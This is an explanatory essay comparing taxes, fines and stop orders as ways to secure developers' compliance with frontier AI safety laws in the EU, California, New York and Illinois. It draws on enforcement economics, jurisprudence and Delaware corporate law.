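# Do financial penalties or taxes secure compliance with AI safety requirements as well as direct mandates?

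## Commands, penalties and taxes, and how AI safety laws use them

AI safety regulation requires companies building the most capable AI models to look for serious dangers in them and reduce those dangers. For instance, a company may have to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, or guard the model's files against theft. The European Union adopted rules of this kind in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have followed. A legislature can order companies to take a safety measure, charge them for not taking it, or combine the two. The question is whether more developers take the measure when the law orders it than when the law only charges them for omitting it.

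### One requirement, written three ways

A rule on testing models before release could be written as a tax, with no duty to test. A developer that released an untested model would owe the treasury $50 million, but the release would be lawful. The developer would report it, pay and carry on, much as a factory pays a levy on its emissions.

As a direct mandate with a penalty, the rule would require developers to test before release and allow the regulator to fine those that don't up to $50 million. The sum is the same, but releasing an untested model now breaks the law. The legislature could also back the mandate with a stop order, which lets a regulator or court keep the untested model off the market, or withdraw it, until the developer has run the test.

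Most mandates already carry a money penalty. Breaking a speed limit, for example, usually leads to a fine. The useful comparison is therefore between a tax, a mandate with a penalty and a mandate with a stop order, rather than between law and money. Even these categories overlap. Legislators can call the same payment a tax or a penalty, and the US Supreme Court once upheld as a tax a charge for going without health insurance that the statute called a penalty. A stop order usually needs a further sanction for companies that ignore it.

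The form of a rule can matter even when the sum of money does not change. Suppose ten developers each plan to release a model and are required to test it first. The test would cost $10 million for six of them and $20 million for the other four, whose models are larger. The fine for skipping the test is $50 million, and the regulator manages to impose and collect it in three cases out of ten. The expected penalty is $15 million, which is the $50 million fine multiplied by the 30% chance of having to pay it. A developer that considers only money will test if the test costs less than that. Six developers test and four do not, so the compliance rate, the share of developers subject to the rule that meet it, is 60%.

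That result assumes that paying the fine ends the matter. Such a fine is a priced penalty, which the developer can treat as the cost of skipping the test. Suppose the law instead imposes a continuing duty, so that a developer who pays the $50 million must still run the test. The four developers with larger models then face a three-in-ten chance of losing $70 million if they skip it. Their average loss would be $21 million, compared with $20 million for testing at the start. All ten developers therefore test, although the fine and the odds of detection have not changed.

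The margin is thin, because the four would go back to skipping the test if it cost them more than about $21.4 million. A test after release also does less good than one before. If the tax authority collected $50 million from every developer that released an untested model, all ten would test even without a duty to do so, so the example doesn't show that a tax is weak. The compliance rate also depends on what counts as meeting the rule, such as whether a perfunctory test is enough.

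### What the laws require of frontier developers

The main AI safety laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California and New York cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and impose their heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU threshold is lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models as posing "systemic risk".

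| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Evaluate and test models with systemic risk, reduce the risks, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents, make no false statements | As in California, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
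| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | State attorney general, in a civil action | State attorney general, in a civil action; a state office handles disclosure |
| Stop order | Yes: restriction, withdrawal or recall | None in the penalty section | None in the act |
| Applies from | Duties 2 August 2025, enforcement powers 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

EU law explicitly requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The wording appears in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*.

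Under *Article 101*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a corrective measure. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. Christoph also gives a lower cap of 1% of turnover for failures to supply information or access, but the text in force has a single cap for every kind of breach.

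The Commission can also act on the model itself. Under *Article 93*, as published by the European Commission, it may "request" that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has identified, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that fails to carry out the requested measure faces the Article 101 fine, so the EU's ordinary stop order also ultimately depends on a financial penalty. Alternatively, the provider can offer commitments in a "structured dialogue", and the Commission can then make them binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies offer to change their conduct to close a case without a finding against them.

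The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules, introduced a stronger power in July 2026. When there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission may order interim measures on an initial finding of infringement, even before it opens formal proceedings. These measures can include keeping a model off the market, which makes them the closest thing in current AI law to the stop order in the testing example. A provider may be able to challenge the regulation's legal basis, because the articles of the AI Act on which it relies authorise the Commission to set procedures for evaluations and fines, and a power to block a model is arguably more than procedure.

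The EU duty to comply continues, for the most part, after a fine. The Commission must consider how long a breach lasted when it sets the amount, and its five-year deadline for fining a continuing breach starts only on the day the breach ends. The Commission can still ask a provider that has paid to comply, and can fine it again for ignoring the request. But it may lack the power to impose periodic penalty payments, which build up daily until a company complies. Article 101 mentions these payments among the amounts the Commission must set, but explicitly grants only a power to fine.

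The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes technical dialogues with providers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, moved deadlines for high-risk AI systems, which come under a separate part of the Act (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on 2 August.

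### The American state laws

The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It requires a large developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law does not prescribe a test, but a developer breaks the law if it skips a pre-release test that it promised in its framework.

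*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, published by Public.Law, sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million.

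The total penalty under SB 53 depends heavily on what "per violation" means, which the penalty section does not explain. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*, part of another California AI statute, makes each day of breach a separate violation and lets public lawyers seek an injunction, a court order to stop, in some cases. SB 53's penalty section has neither feature. An attorney general could argue that every missed requirement or every non-compliant model counts separately, but the total would rise only if a court agreed.

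New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) originally set much higher maximum penalties than it does now. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut both maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation could originally have cost a developer $10 million and can now cost it $1 million, while the limit for later violations fell from $30 million to $3 million. The codified version, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, has the lower figures and gives private citizens no right to sue under the act.

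The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) imposes duties that resemble California's but gives developers less time to report incidents. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments no later than the day they deploy a new model. In the act, "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

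Under this law, a developer may change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days of any material change. A company that finds its own test too expensive can therefore drop its promise to run it and still comply, provided the framework covers the topics on the statutory list. A high compliance rate would show that developers keep the promises they have chosen to make, but not that they all run demanding tests.

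New York also has a rule that is worded as a ban but carries a very small penalty. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The main sanction for breaking this rule is $1,000 a day, plus whatever the developer owes. Over a full year, the daily amount comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer class.

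The EU allows much larger fines than California or New York. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in revenue releases four models without running the tests it promised in its framework, and each release counts as one violation. California could collect at most $4 million. New York could collect $10 million, with $1 million for the first release and $3 million for each of the other three. Under the EU cap, a single fine could reach about $300 million.

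A developer that pays the penalty must still follow the framework, but neither state's penalty clause orders it to remedy the breach by going back to run the missing test. For a release that has already happened, payment may well end the case. The laws are written as mandates but operate close to priced penalties, though New York partly corrects this by setting a higher maximum for repeat violations.

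An attorney general might still ask a court for an injunction under general law. The New York act has no injunction clause, but it expressly leaves existing remedies in place, which supports such a request. American legislators have also moved away from rules about shutting models down. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed duties concerning the full shutdown of models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has such a provision.

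Senate Bill 315, signed on 6 July 2026, makes Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers' safety practices, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. The audits begin in 2028. The law's ban on false statements takes effect on 1 January 2027, and only the attorney general can bring civil enforcement actions, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

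### Federal law, and the missing tax

No federal statute has displaced these state laws. The attempts to displace them so far have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The executive order, issued in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

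The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced on 23 July 2026, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas make up most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover. One of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, released an outline on 19 November that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that Trahan may go ahead without the bill's Republican co-author. In early December, speakers on a panel were still arguing over whether Congress should override the states at all (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

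The federal government can nonetheless issue orders under laws written for other purposes. On 12 June 2026, according to CSIS, it issued an export control directive that blocked people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. A general power to stop dangerous releases would require new legislation, and the Leadership Now Project, a business group, asked for such a power in November.

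No major AI safety law examined here relies on a tax alone. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice and a proposal from Anthropic, and describes no tax in any of them. The closest is New York's levy to fund the regulator's running costs, but the clause doesn't tie a developer's share to its safety practices, so the levy gives developers no reason to test. Proposals to tax unsafe AI development exist, but until a government adopts one, evidence on how companies respond to a tax without an accompanying mandate has to come from economic theory, experiments and other industries.

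## What economic theory predicts when enforcement is imperfect

Economists have compared mandates with taxes most closely for pollution. A government can limit how much a factory emits or tax each unit of emissions, but either way its inspectors see only part of what the factory does. Whether a tax then works better than a mandate depends largely on whether firms can choose how far to break the rule and whether the regulator can measure what it taxes.

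### Compliance as a purchase

Most of these models build on *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968), which applied the ordinary economics of choice to law-breaking. In Becker's account, a person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds that of the best other use of the same time and money. A harsher punishment, or a higher chance of being convicted and punished, makes offences less attractive and so reduces their number.

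According to Heyes (2000), *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a firm with a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to install a filter, therefore complies if doing so costs no more than the expected penalty. The ten developers in the earlier example followed this rule.

By this rule, a fine and a tax of equal expected size have the same effect. The developers' 30% chance of a $50 million fine would weigh the same as a certain tax of $15 million. A cautious firm would give the fine somewhat more weight than the tax. Under a formula in Sandmo's *Efficient Environmental Policy with Imperfect Compliance* (2002), if losing a dollar matters 50% more to a firm after a fine than it would without one, the firm treats a 30% chance of punishment roughly as if it were 39%.

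This comparison assumes that the authority collects the tax from everyone who owes it. Most tax authorities rely on firms to report what they owe, and firms can lie.

### Why hiding emissions need not increase them

Harford built that possibility into a model in *Firm behavior under imperfectly enforceable pollution standards and taxes* (1978). Let *e* be a firm's emissions and C(*e*) the cost of keeping them down to that level, which rises as *e* falls. Under a standard, the law allows emissions of *s*. With probability *p* the regulator discovers any excess and imposes a fine F, which grows with the size of the excess. The firm chooses *e* to minimise

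C(*e*) + *p*F(*e* − *s*).

The firm cuts emissions until cutting one more unit would cost as much as it would save in expected fines. In symbols, −C′(*e*) = *p*F′(*e* − *s*), where the prime marks the change from one more unit. If the regulator inspects less often, each cut saves less in expected fines, so the firm pollutes more.

Under a tax, the firm reports emissions of *r* and pays *t* on each reported unit. It risks the fine only on what it hides, so it minimises

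C(*e*) + *tr* + *p*F(*e* − *r*).

The firm hides emissions until hiding one more unit would add as much to the expected fine as reporting it would add to the tax bill, so *t* = *p*F′(*e* − *r*). It cuts emissions until cutting one more unit would cost as much as it would save in expected fines, so −C′(*e*) = *p*F′(*e* − *r*). Together, these give −C′(*e*) = *t*. Actual emissions therefore depend on the tax rate alone, and weaker enforcement changes only how much the firm reports.

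For example, suppose a firm would emit 10 units without regulation, and cutting emissions to *e* units costs ½(10 − *e*)². The expected fine on a hidden excess of *v* units is *v*². A standard of 4 units and a tax of 6 per unit are equally strict for a firm that can hide nothing, because it would emit 4 units under either. The table gives the results when the firm can hide emissions, first with the full expected fine and then with smaller ones.

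| Expected fine on a hidden excess *v* | Emissions under a standard of 4 | Emissions under a tax of 6 | Emissions reported under the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v*² | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| ¾*v*² | 6.4 | 4 | 0 |
| ½*v*² | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| ¼*v*² | 8 | 6.7 | 0 |

With the full fine, the firm exceeds the standard by 2 units. Under the tax, it lies about 3 of its 4 units of emissions but emits no more than an honest firm would. The tax costs the firm 33 in abatement, tax and expected fines, compared with 12 under the standard.

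The tax keeps emissions at 4 only while the firm has a reason to report some of them. At the full expected fine, hiding the fourth unit would add 8 to the expected fine, so the firm reports it and pays 6 in tax. Halving the fine reduces the 8 to 4, and the firm hides everything. It then pays no tax, so raising the rate from 6 to 60 would change nothing. Only the threat of the fine still limits emissions, as under the standard, and they rise to 5. In this example, the tax stops holding emissions at 4 when the expected fine falls to three quarters of its original level. Sandmo's general condition is that, at the emissions level the firm would choose if it reported honestly, the expected fine for hiding the last unit must exceed the tax saved by hiding it.

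The tax still does better than the standard after the break, but only because this fine grows faster than the excess. The firm hides all 5 of its units under the tax but only 3 under the standard, so the fine on the last hidden unit is higher under the tax. If the expected fine were a flat 5 per hidden unit, emissions would be 5 under either rule. If it were a flat 7, the firm would obey either rule and emit 4.

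Many safety duties are also all-or-nothing, since a developer either runs a promised test or skips it. If the law taxes developers who skip the test and fines those who hide the omission, a developer that skips it will choose whichever is cheaper, the tax or the expected fine. It will therefore run the test only if the test costs less than both. Under a mandate with the same expected fine, it will run the test if that costs less than the expected fine. If the expected fine is $15 million and the tax is $12 million, a developer whose test costs $13 million would run it under the mandate, but would otherwise skip it and pay the tax. For such duties, then, a tax secures at most as much compliance as a mandate, unless the tax authority catches more omissions or punishes them more heavily.

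### An order that works like a tax

In *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, Harford (1987) pointed out that a pollution tax is essentially a fine for exceeding a standard of zero. A standard can therefore share the tax's advantage, but only if the law imposes a fixed fine for each unit of excess a firm admits and a separate penalty for hiding any.

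In the example, a standard of half a unit with a fine of 6 on each admitted unit of excess yields emissions of 4, as the tax does. A standard of 4 with the same fine yields emissions of 6, because the firm still finds it cheaper to admit no excess. The lower emissions depend on a charge that is sure to apply to admitted conduct, from a low enough starting point, whether the legislature calls it a tax or a fine.

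Harford found that a higher fine on admitted violations reduces pollution but tends to increase concealment. Heyes describes a related model by Livernois and McKenna, in which a firm that reports a breakdown of its pollution-control equipment must also repair it. If the fine for the breakdown is too high, firms stay silent and leave the equipment broken. The same risk applies to the incident reports that California and New York require from AI developers. A heavy penalty for the failure behind an incident gives a developer a reason to hide the incident, unless the penalty for hiding it is even heavier.

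Sandmo found that the tax result holds if the chance of detection depends only on how much a firm hides. It holds for both risk-averse and risk-neutral firms, and even if firms disagree about the odds of an inspection, which would matter under new AI laws with little record of enforcement. It can fail if heavy emissions attract inspectors whatever the firm reports, for example because dead fish wash up nearby.

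### When the regulator does not know the costs

The analysis so far has assumed that the regulator knows what it costs to cut emissions. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked whether a price or an order works better when the regulator has to estimate that cost. He compared them by total benefits minus total costs, assuming perfect enforcement. A price fixes the cost of the last unit cut and lets the quantity vary, while an order fixes the quantity and lets that cost vary.

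The same firm might face either a tax of 6 or a limit of 4, with each unit costing 2 more or 2 less to cut than the regulator expected. Under the tax, the firm emits 6 units if cutting costs more and 2 if it costs less. Under the limit, it emits 4 in both cases. The better choice depends on how quickly harm grows as emissions rise. The limit is worth 4 more on average if each additional unit does 3 more harm than the one before it, but the tax is worth 1 more on average if that increase is only 0.5.

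Weitzman's general formula for the advantage of prices is

σ²(C″ − |B″|) / 2C″².

Here σ² measures the uncertainty about costs, C″ is how steeply the cost of each further unit of control rises, and |B″| is how steeply the benefit of each further unit falls. Prices do better than quantities if C″ is larger than |B″|, and worse if it is smaller. Weitzman also argued that planners will often prefer quantities because prices can go badly wrong in more situations. In an emergency rescue that needs a set number of flights, a government would do better to order the planes than to offer a price and hope that enough arrive.

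Mandates look better suited to AI safety if a small shortfall in precautions could sharply raise the chance of a catastrophe. That is plausible for securing a dangerous model's files, where one gap may defeat the other protections, but nobody has measured how quickly the risk rises as precautions fall short. The structure of the industry also favors mandates. In Weitzman's model, the case for prices is stronger when many producers have unrelated costs, because a single price leads those with low costs to do more and those with high costs to do less. A small number of developers build the most advanced models using similar methods, so their costs probably move together.

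Montero (2002), in *Prices versus quantities with incomplete enforcement*, added cheating to Weitzman's comparison. If the regulator knows the costs and benefits, it can do equally well with either instrument, provided it allows for cheating in the design. If it doesn't know them, weak enforcement favours quantities. Montero (2004), in *Markets for Environmental Protection*, restates the result as a formula:

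γσ²(C″ − (2 − γ)|B″|) / 2C″².

The new term γ is the share of would-be cheats who comply in any given period. It depends on the chance that an inspector visits a firm claiming to comply and on a rule that a firm caught cheating must comply in the next period. If inspectors visit one in four of the firms claiming to comply, γ is 0.2, and a tax does better than a limit only if the cost curve is at least 1.8 times as steep as the benefit curve. In the example where the tax was worth 1 more than the limit, that advantage shrinks to 0.04.

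Quantities gain because more firms break the rule when control turns out to be expensive, so the amount of control falls when it costs most. Montero's result is therefore a poor argument that orders secure more compliance, since the benefit comes from firms that disobey. Montero's quantities are also tradable permits, which let a firm with high costs pay another to cut instead. A uniform order, such as a duty on every developer to run the same test, lacks that flexibility. Montero notes that uniform standards make high-cost firms do too much and low-cost firms too little.

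### How small fines can still work

Becker's rule implies that firms will ignore a fine well below the cost of complying. Yet regulators have reported high compliance even when fines are very low. Heyes cites figures from Connecticut, where in an average year the authorities issued notices for about 800 known violations and imposed penalties in only 21 cases, with an average penalty of $221.

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation, which Heyes sets out. The regulator sorts firms into two groups based on the result of their last inspection. If it catches a firm in the good group violating the rules, it imposes no fine but moves the firm to the bad group. A firm in the bad group pays the maximum fine for a violation and can return to the good group by complying. Its incentive to comply is therefore both the fine it avoids now and the gentler treatment it will receive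 later.

Suppose complying costs $15 million a year, the maximum fine is $10 million and the regulator inspects every firm every year. If the regulator fined every violation, firms would always violate and pay $10 million a year. With two groups, a firm can violate for free one year and comply the next, at an average cost of $7.5 million a year. Firms therefore alternate, and the compliance rate rises from zero to 50% without anyone paying a fine.

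This leverage is limited because a firm can always violate every year and pay the maximum penalty each time, so no inspection scheme can make it spend more than that on average. In this example, the firm will comply at most two thirds of the time. With a test that costs $10 million and California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, a developer concerned only with money would test at most one release in ten, assuming each untested release counted as a single violation.

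Later research weakens the explanation further. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that Harrington's results may not hold if firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their costs. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) had people play the role of Harrington's firms in a laboratory and found that their compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts.

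Heyes and Rickman offered another explanation in *Regulatory dealing* (1999). A regulator that oversees a firm in several areas can tolerate a breach in one in return for compliance in another. Suppose compliance costs $15 million in each of two areas and the fine is $10 million in each. Without a deal, the firm would breach both requirements and pay $20 million in fines. It would therefore accept a deal to spend $15 million complying in one area if the regulator waived the fine in the other. The same deal would reduce compliance if the firm would otherwise have complied in both areas.

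Both kinds of leverage suit a regulator that deals repeatedly with a few large companies, as an AI regulator would. New York's higher maximum penalty for repeat violations resembles the tougher penalties for Harrington's second group, and Illinois's annual audits could serve as the regular inspections. A one-off tax bill gives the government less to bargain with, although a tax authority could also audit past evaders more often.

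### A measurable base

Harford's tax requires a measurable quantity. Emissions can be measured, and Sandmo assumes that an inspection reveals the true amount. AI safety has no agreed unit. Training compute can be measured, and the AI laws already use it as a threshold, but taxing it would reward developers for training smaller models rather than for testing large ones. A tax on serious incidents would be more closely tied to harm, but the worst incidents are rare, and developers would pay only after the damage had occurred.

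A legislature could instead tax a shortfall in safety effort, such as hours of adversarial testing. Harford noted that the 1987 model extends easily to effort. The regulator would still need to verify the effort, and a developer could avoid the tax by filling the hours with easy tests.

In Weitzman's example of open-pit mining, nobody could easily record how much pollution seeped from a mine into the ground, but an inspector could readily check whether the operator had installed a given technology. Weitzman wrote that if only a pass-or-fail check is cheap, prices may be at a great disadvantage from the start. Many AI safety measures fit that description. An official can more easily check whether a developer ran the tests in its published framework than measure how much risk remained afterwards. The advantage is smaller for the EU's duty to use state-of-the-art methods, because someone must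 judge whether the methods qualify.

A regulator can also charge for a rough estimate of the harm. Montero describes how Santiago did this for about 600 sources of airborne particles. Officials assumed each source emitted the most it could in a year, which they estimated from features such as its size and fuel. Montero found that flexible permits could lead to more pollution than a uniform standard because these estimates did not account for how much each plant actually produced. This could happen if the plants that produce the most choose to pay rather than clean up.

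A flat tax of $15 million on the ten developers would have a similar flaw, because the four that paid instead of testing would be those with the larger models. If larger models are also more dangerous, a compliance rate of 60% overstates the protection. A mandate with an expected fine of $15 million has the same flaw, but a stop order doesn't let those four pay instead of testing.

Charging a fixed sum for each untested release could avoid the need to find a unit to tax. But that makes compliance a yes-or-no choice again, and the tax loses the advantage that Harford found.

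### Solvency, inspection and obligation

The models also assume that a firm can pay whatever it owes. That is reasonable for the fines in current AI law, since even the EU's usual maximum is 3% of turnover. It is doubtful only for sums as large as the damage from a catastrophe. Models of AI races and of judgment-proof developers (those unable to pay full damages) cover that case.

Inspectors may not find what they look for, because firms can invest in being hard to inspect. Heyes gives the example of firms buying land around a plant to keep monitoring equipment at a distance. In Heyes's model, more frequent inspections or higher fines can encourage this and leave the environment worse off, whereas more thorough inspections push firms towards plants that are easier to check. An AI developer could make itself harder to inspect by keeping few records of its internal tests.

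The calculations give no weight to a sense of obligation. Becker includes law-abidingness in a single variable that covers every influence on offending other than the chance and size of punishment. Heyes reports that economists' estimated models of how firms report still predict some honest reporting when enforcement is set to zero. That honesty might do more to secure compliance with an order than with a tax. Sandmo quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that a fee buys the right to do something, while a fine leaves the offence on the record. The legal scholar Robert Cooter draws a similar distinction between prices and sanctions. If developers see taxes and orders this way, an order could secure more compliance than a tax of the same expected size, even if the two are equal in Becker's calculations.

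## What the law adds to a command beyond the payment

In Becker's calculations, a guaranteed tax of $15 million is equivalent to a 30% chance of a $50 million fine. Lawyers have argued for more than a century about what such a comparison leaves out. They point to obligation, since people may obey an order even if they would happily pay a charge instead of complying. They also point to legal consequences that matter even to a developer that cares only about money, such as whether shareholders can sue the directors or whether the company can deduct the payment from its taxable income.

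### Prices and sanctions

*Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) distinguishes a price, which the state charges for conduct it permits, from a sanction, which it imposes for conduct it forbids. Living Economics, a teaching site, illustrates this with traffic fines. Courts rarely charge repeat offenders more for illegal parking, so motorists can treat the ticket as the price of a convenient space, but judges readily raise the penalty when a drunk driver reoffends. By that test, New York's AI penalty, whose maximum triples after the first violation, looks more like a sanction than California's does.

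A price rises gradually as the conduct increases, while a sanction usually applies in full to anyone who crosses the legal line.

Suppose a developer is deciding how many hours of adversarial testing to do, and *h* hours cost $10*h*² in total. Each hour then costs more than the last, and the 600th costs about $12,000. If the law charges $12,000 for every hour short of 1,000, the developer stops at 600 hours. If the charge falls by a tenth, the developer stops at 540.

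Now suppose the law requires 1,000 hours of testing, and any shortfall carries an expected penalty of $15 million. A thousand hours cost $10 million, so the developer does them all. Cutting the expected penalty by a tenth would not change how much it tests, but raising the requirement to 1,100 hours, which cost $12.1 million, would add 100 hours.

This is Cooter's general prediction, according to *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), the magazine *Regulation*'s digest of his article. People respond to moderate changes in a price, but under a sanction they respond more to where the legislature draws the line. The prediction assumes the sanction is more than large enough to deter most people. If the expected penalty in the example drops below $10 million, the developer does no testing, because 900 hours would bring the same penalty as none, whereas under a price it would still do some.

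Cooter also proposed a rule for choosing between sanctions and prices. Officials should use sanctions if they know what conduct is right but can't measure the harm in each case, and prices if they can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is best. Nobody can measure how much harm a particular untested model will do, so officials can't set an accurate price. They know somewhat more about the right conduct, though EU law has to refer to the state of the art, and California and New York let developers write their own frameworks. On balance the rule favours sanctions for AI safety, but it only weakly supports a detailed order from a regulator that doesn't know which tests work.

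For laws that are hard to classify as prices or sanctions, Cooter suggested looking at intent. A price depends on the harm and ignores the payer's state of mind, whereas a sanction often depends on state of mind and need not vary with the harm. The EU fine is a sanction by this test because it requires intent or negligence. De Geest (2014), in *Irredeemable Acts, Rent Seeking, and the Limits of the Legal System*, suggests that a later scheme by the legal scholar Alex Raskolnikov may be better, because it sorts acts by their intrinsic efficiency instead of by the remedy that suits them. Stealing a rival's model files is plausibly always inefficient, but this is much less clear for skipping one test on a low-risk model.

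### Whether a duty is more than a threat

The classic statement that a fine and a tax are the same is in *The Path of the Law* (1897) by Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge. Holmes advised anyone who wanted to understand the law to look at it as a "bad man" would. The bad man cares only about what the courts will do to him, and sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same size for the same act.

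Holmes could think of only two further disadvantages of doing something illegal. Courts treat a contract to do a prohibited act as unlawful, and a wrongdoer who pays all the damages can't recover a share from the other wrongdoers. Holmes thought both were insignificant, but the first might matter to an AI company, because a customer could try to escape a contract for a model that the developer had released illegally. A modern list would also be longer. In many American states, for example, an injured person can use the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, while a company that paid a tax on a lawful release has breached no statute.

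Holmes made an exception for injunctions. A court can imprison or otherwise punish someone who ignores one, so Holmes accepted that it makes sense to say an injunction imposes a duty. A stop order therefore differs from a tax even for Holmes's "bad man", who cares only about the material consequences of breaking the law.

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that an account of law based only on penalties leaves out people who are willing to do what the law requires once somebody tells them what it is. He later argued that a person who gives a command intends it to replace the hearer's own deliberation. Joseph Raz developed a similar idea. In his terms, a legal duty to run a test gives a developer a reason to run it and a reason not to act on its own weighing of the costs. A tax does not give the second reason, because it invites the developer to weigh those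 costs.

Raz did not think every law deserves this deference. He considered an authority legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by deciding for themselves. AI developers know more about their models than regulators do, which is a reason to let them decide for themselves. But each developer also has a commercial reason to skip a slow test if its rivals will, and a common rule could help all of them run the test, which they would prefer to do if the others did too.

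Hart also noted that when inflation shrinks a fine until offenders pay it cheerfully, they may come to regard it as a mere tax and stop taking the rule seriously. If that is right, a mandate with a very small penalty could lose part of its moral force along with its deterrent force. But Hart and Raz were analysing what law is and what it claims, and neither measured how many people stop weighing costs when they face a duty.

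### Breaking the law for profit

A company is the most likely real example of Holmes's bad man, and some scholars have argued that it should behave like one. In a 1982 article on takeovers and antitrust law, Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel wrote that managers have no general duty to obey regulatory laws when breaking them is profitable. In their view, the penalty measures how much a company should give up to comply. They excluded violence and other acts that people regard as wrong in themselves from this claim.

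The argument holds if the penalty equals the harm. Suppose a breach causes $5 million of damage, the expected fine is $5 million and compliance would cost $8 million. A company that breaks the rule saves $8 million in compliance costs, which is $3 million more than the damage it causes.

*Corporate Compliance with the Law in the Era of Efficiency* (Cynthia Williams, 1998) argues against what it calls "law as price". One objection is that legislators do not normally set fines by estimating harm. Another is that managers who treat a prohibition as a choice between complying and paying override a decision that belongs to elected representatives.

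The first objection applies strongly to current AI law. New York counts an incident that does more than $1 billion of property damage as catastrophic. If skipping a test raised the chance of such an incident by one percentage point, the expected damage would rise by at least $10 million, ten times the maximum penalty for a first violation. Legislators in California and New York also cut their original maximum penalties by 90%, and there is no sign that they did so because they had revised an estimate of the harm. A developer would therefore be wrong to treat the new maximum as a measure of the social cost of an untested release.

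### What a mandate requires of directors

In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, directors who knowingly cause a company to break the law for profit breach their duty of loyalty to it, because the state's statute allows companies to form only for lawful business. Vice Chancellor Leo Strine wrote in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Massey Energy Company* (2011) that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". Shareholders can sue such directors on the company's behalf, and the company's charter can't excuse the directors from damages.

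Under that rule, once a law requires a safety test, directors may not knowingly approve skipping it. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware courts have also required directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings legal problems to their attention, and to respond to warnings. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A frontier developer's board would similarly need some way to learn whether the company had run the tests it promised, and would take a legal risk by ignoring a report that the tests hadn't been run.

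A tax without a duty probably triggers none of these legal consequences. Releasing the untested model would be lawful, and choosing to pay the tax would be a business decision, which courts rarely second-guess. In 2009, for example, the Court of Chancery refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to monitor the business risk of mortgage securities. Directors would still have to make sure the company reported and paid the tax honestly. No court has ruled on a safety tax of this kind, so the contrast with a mandate is an inference from the cases on business risk.

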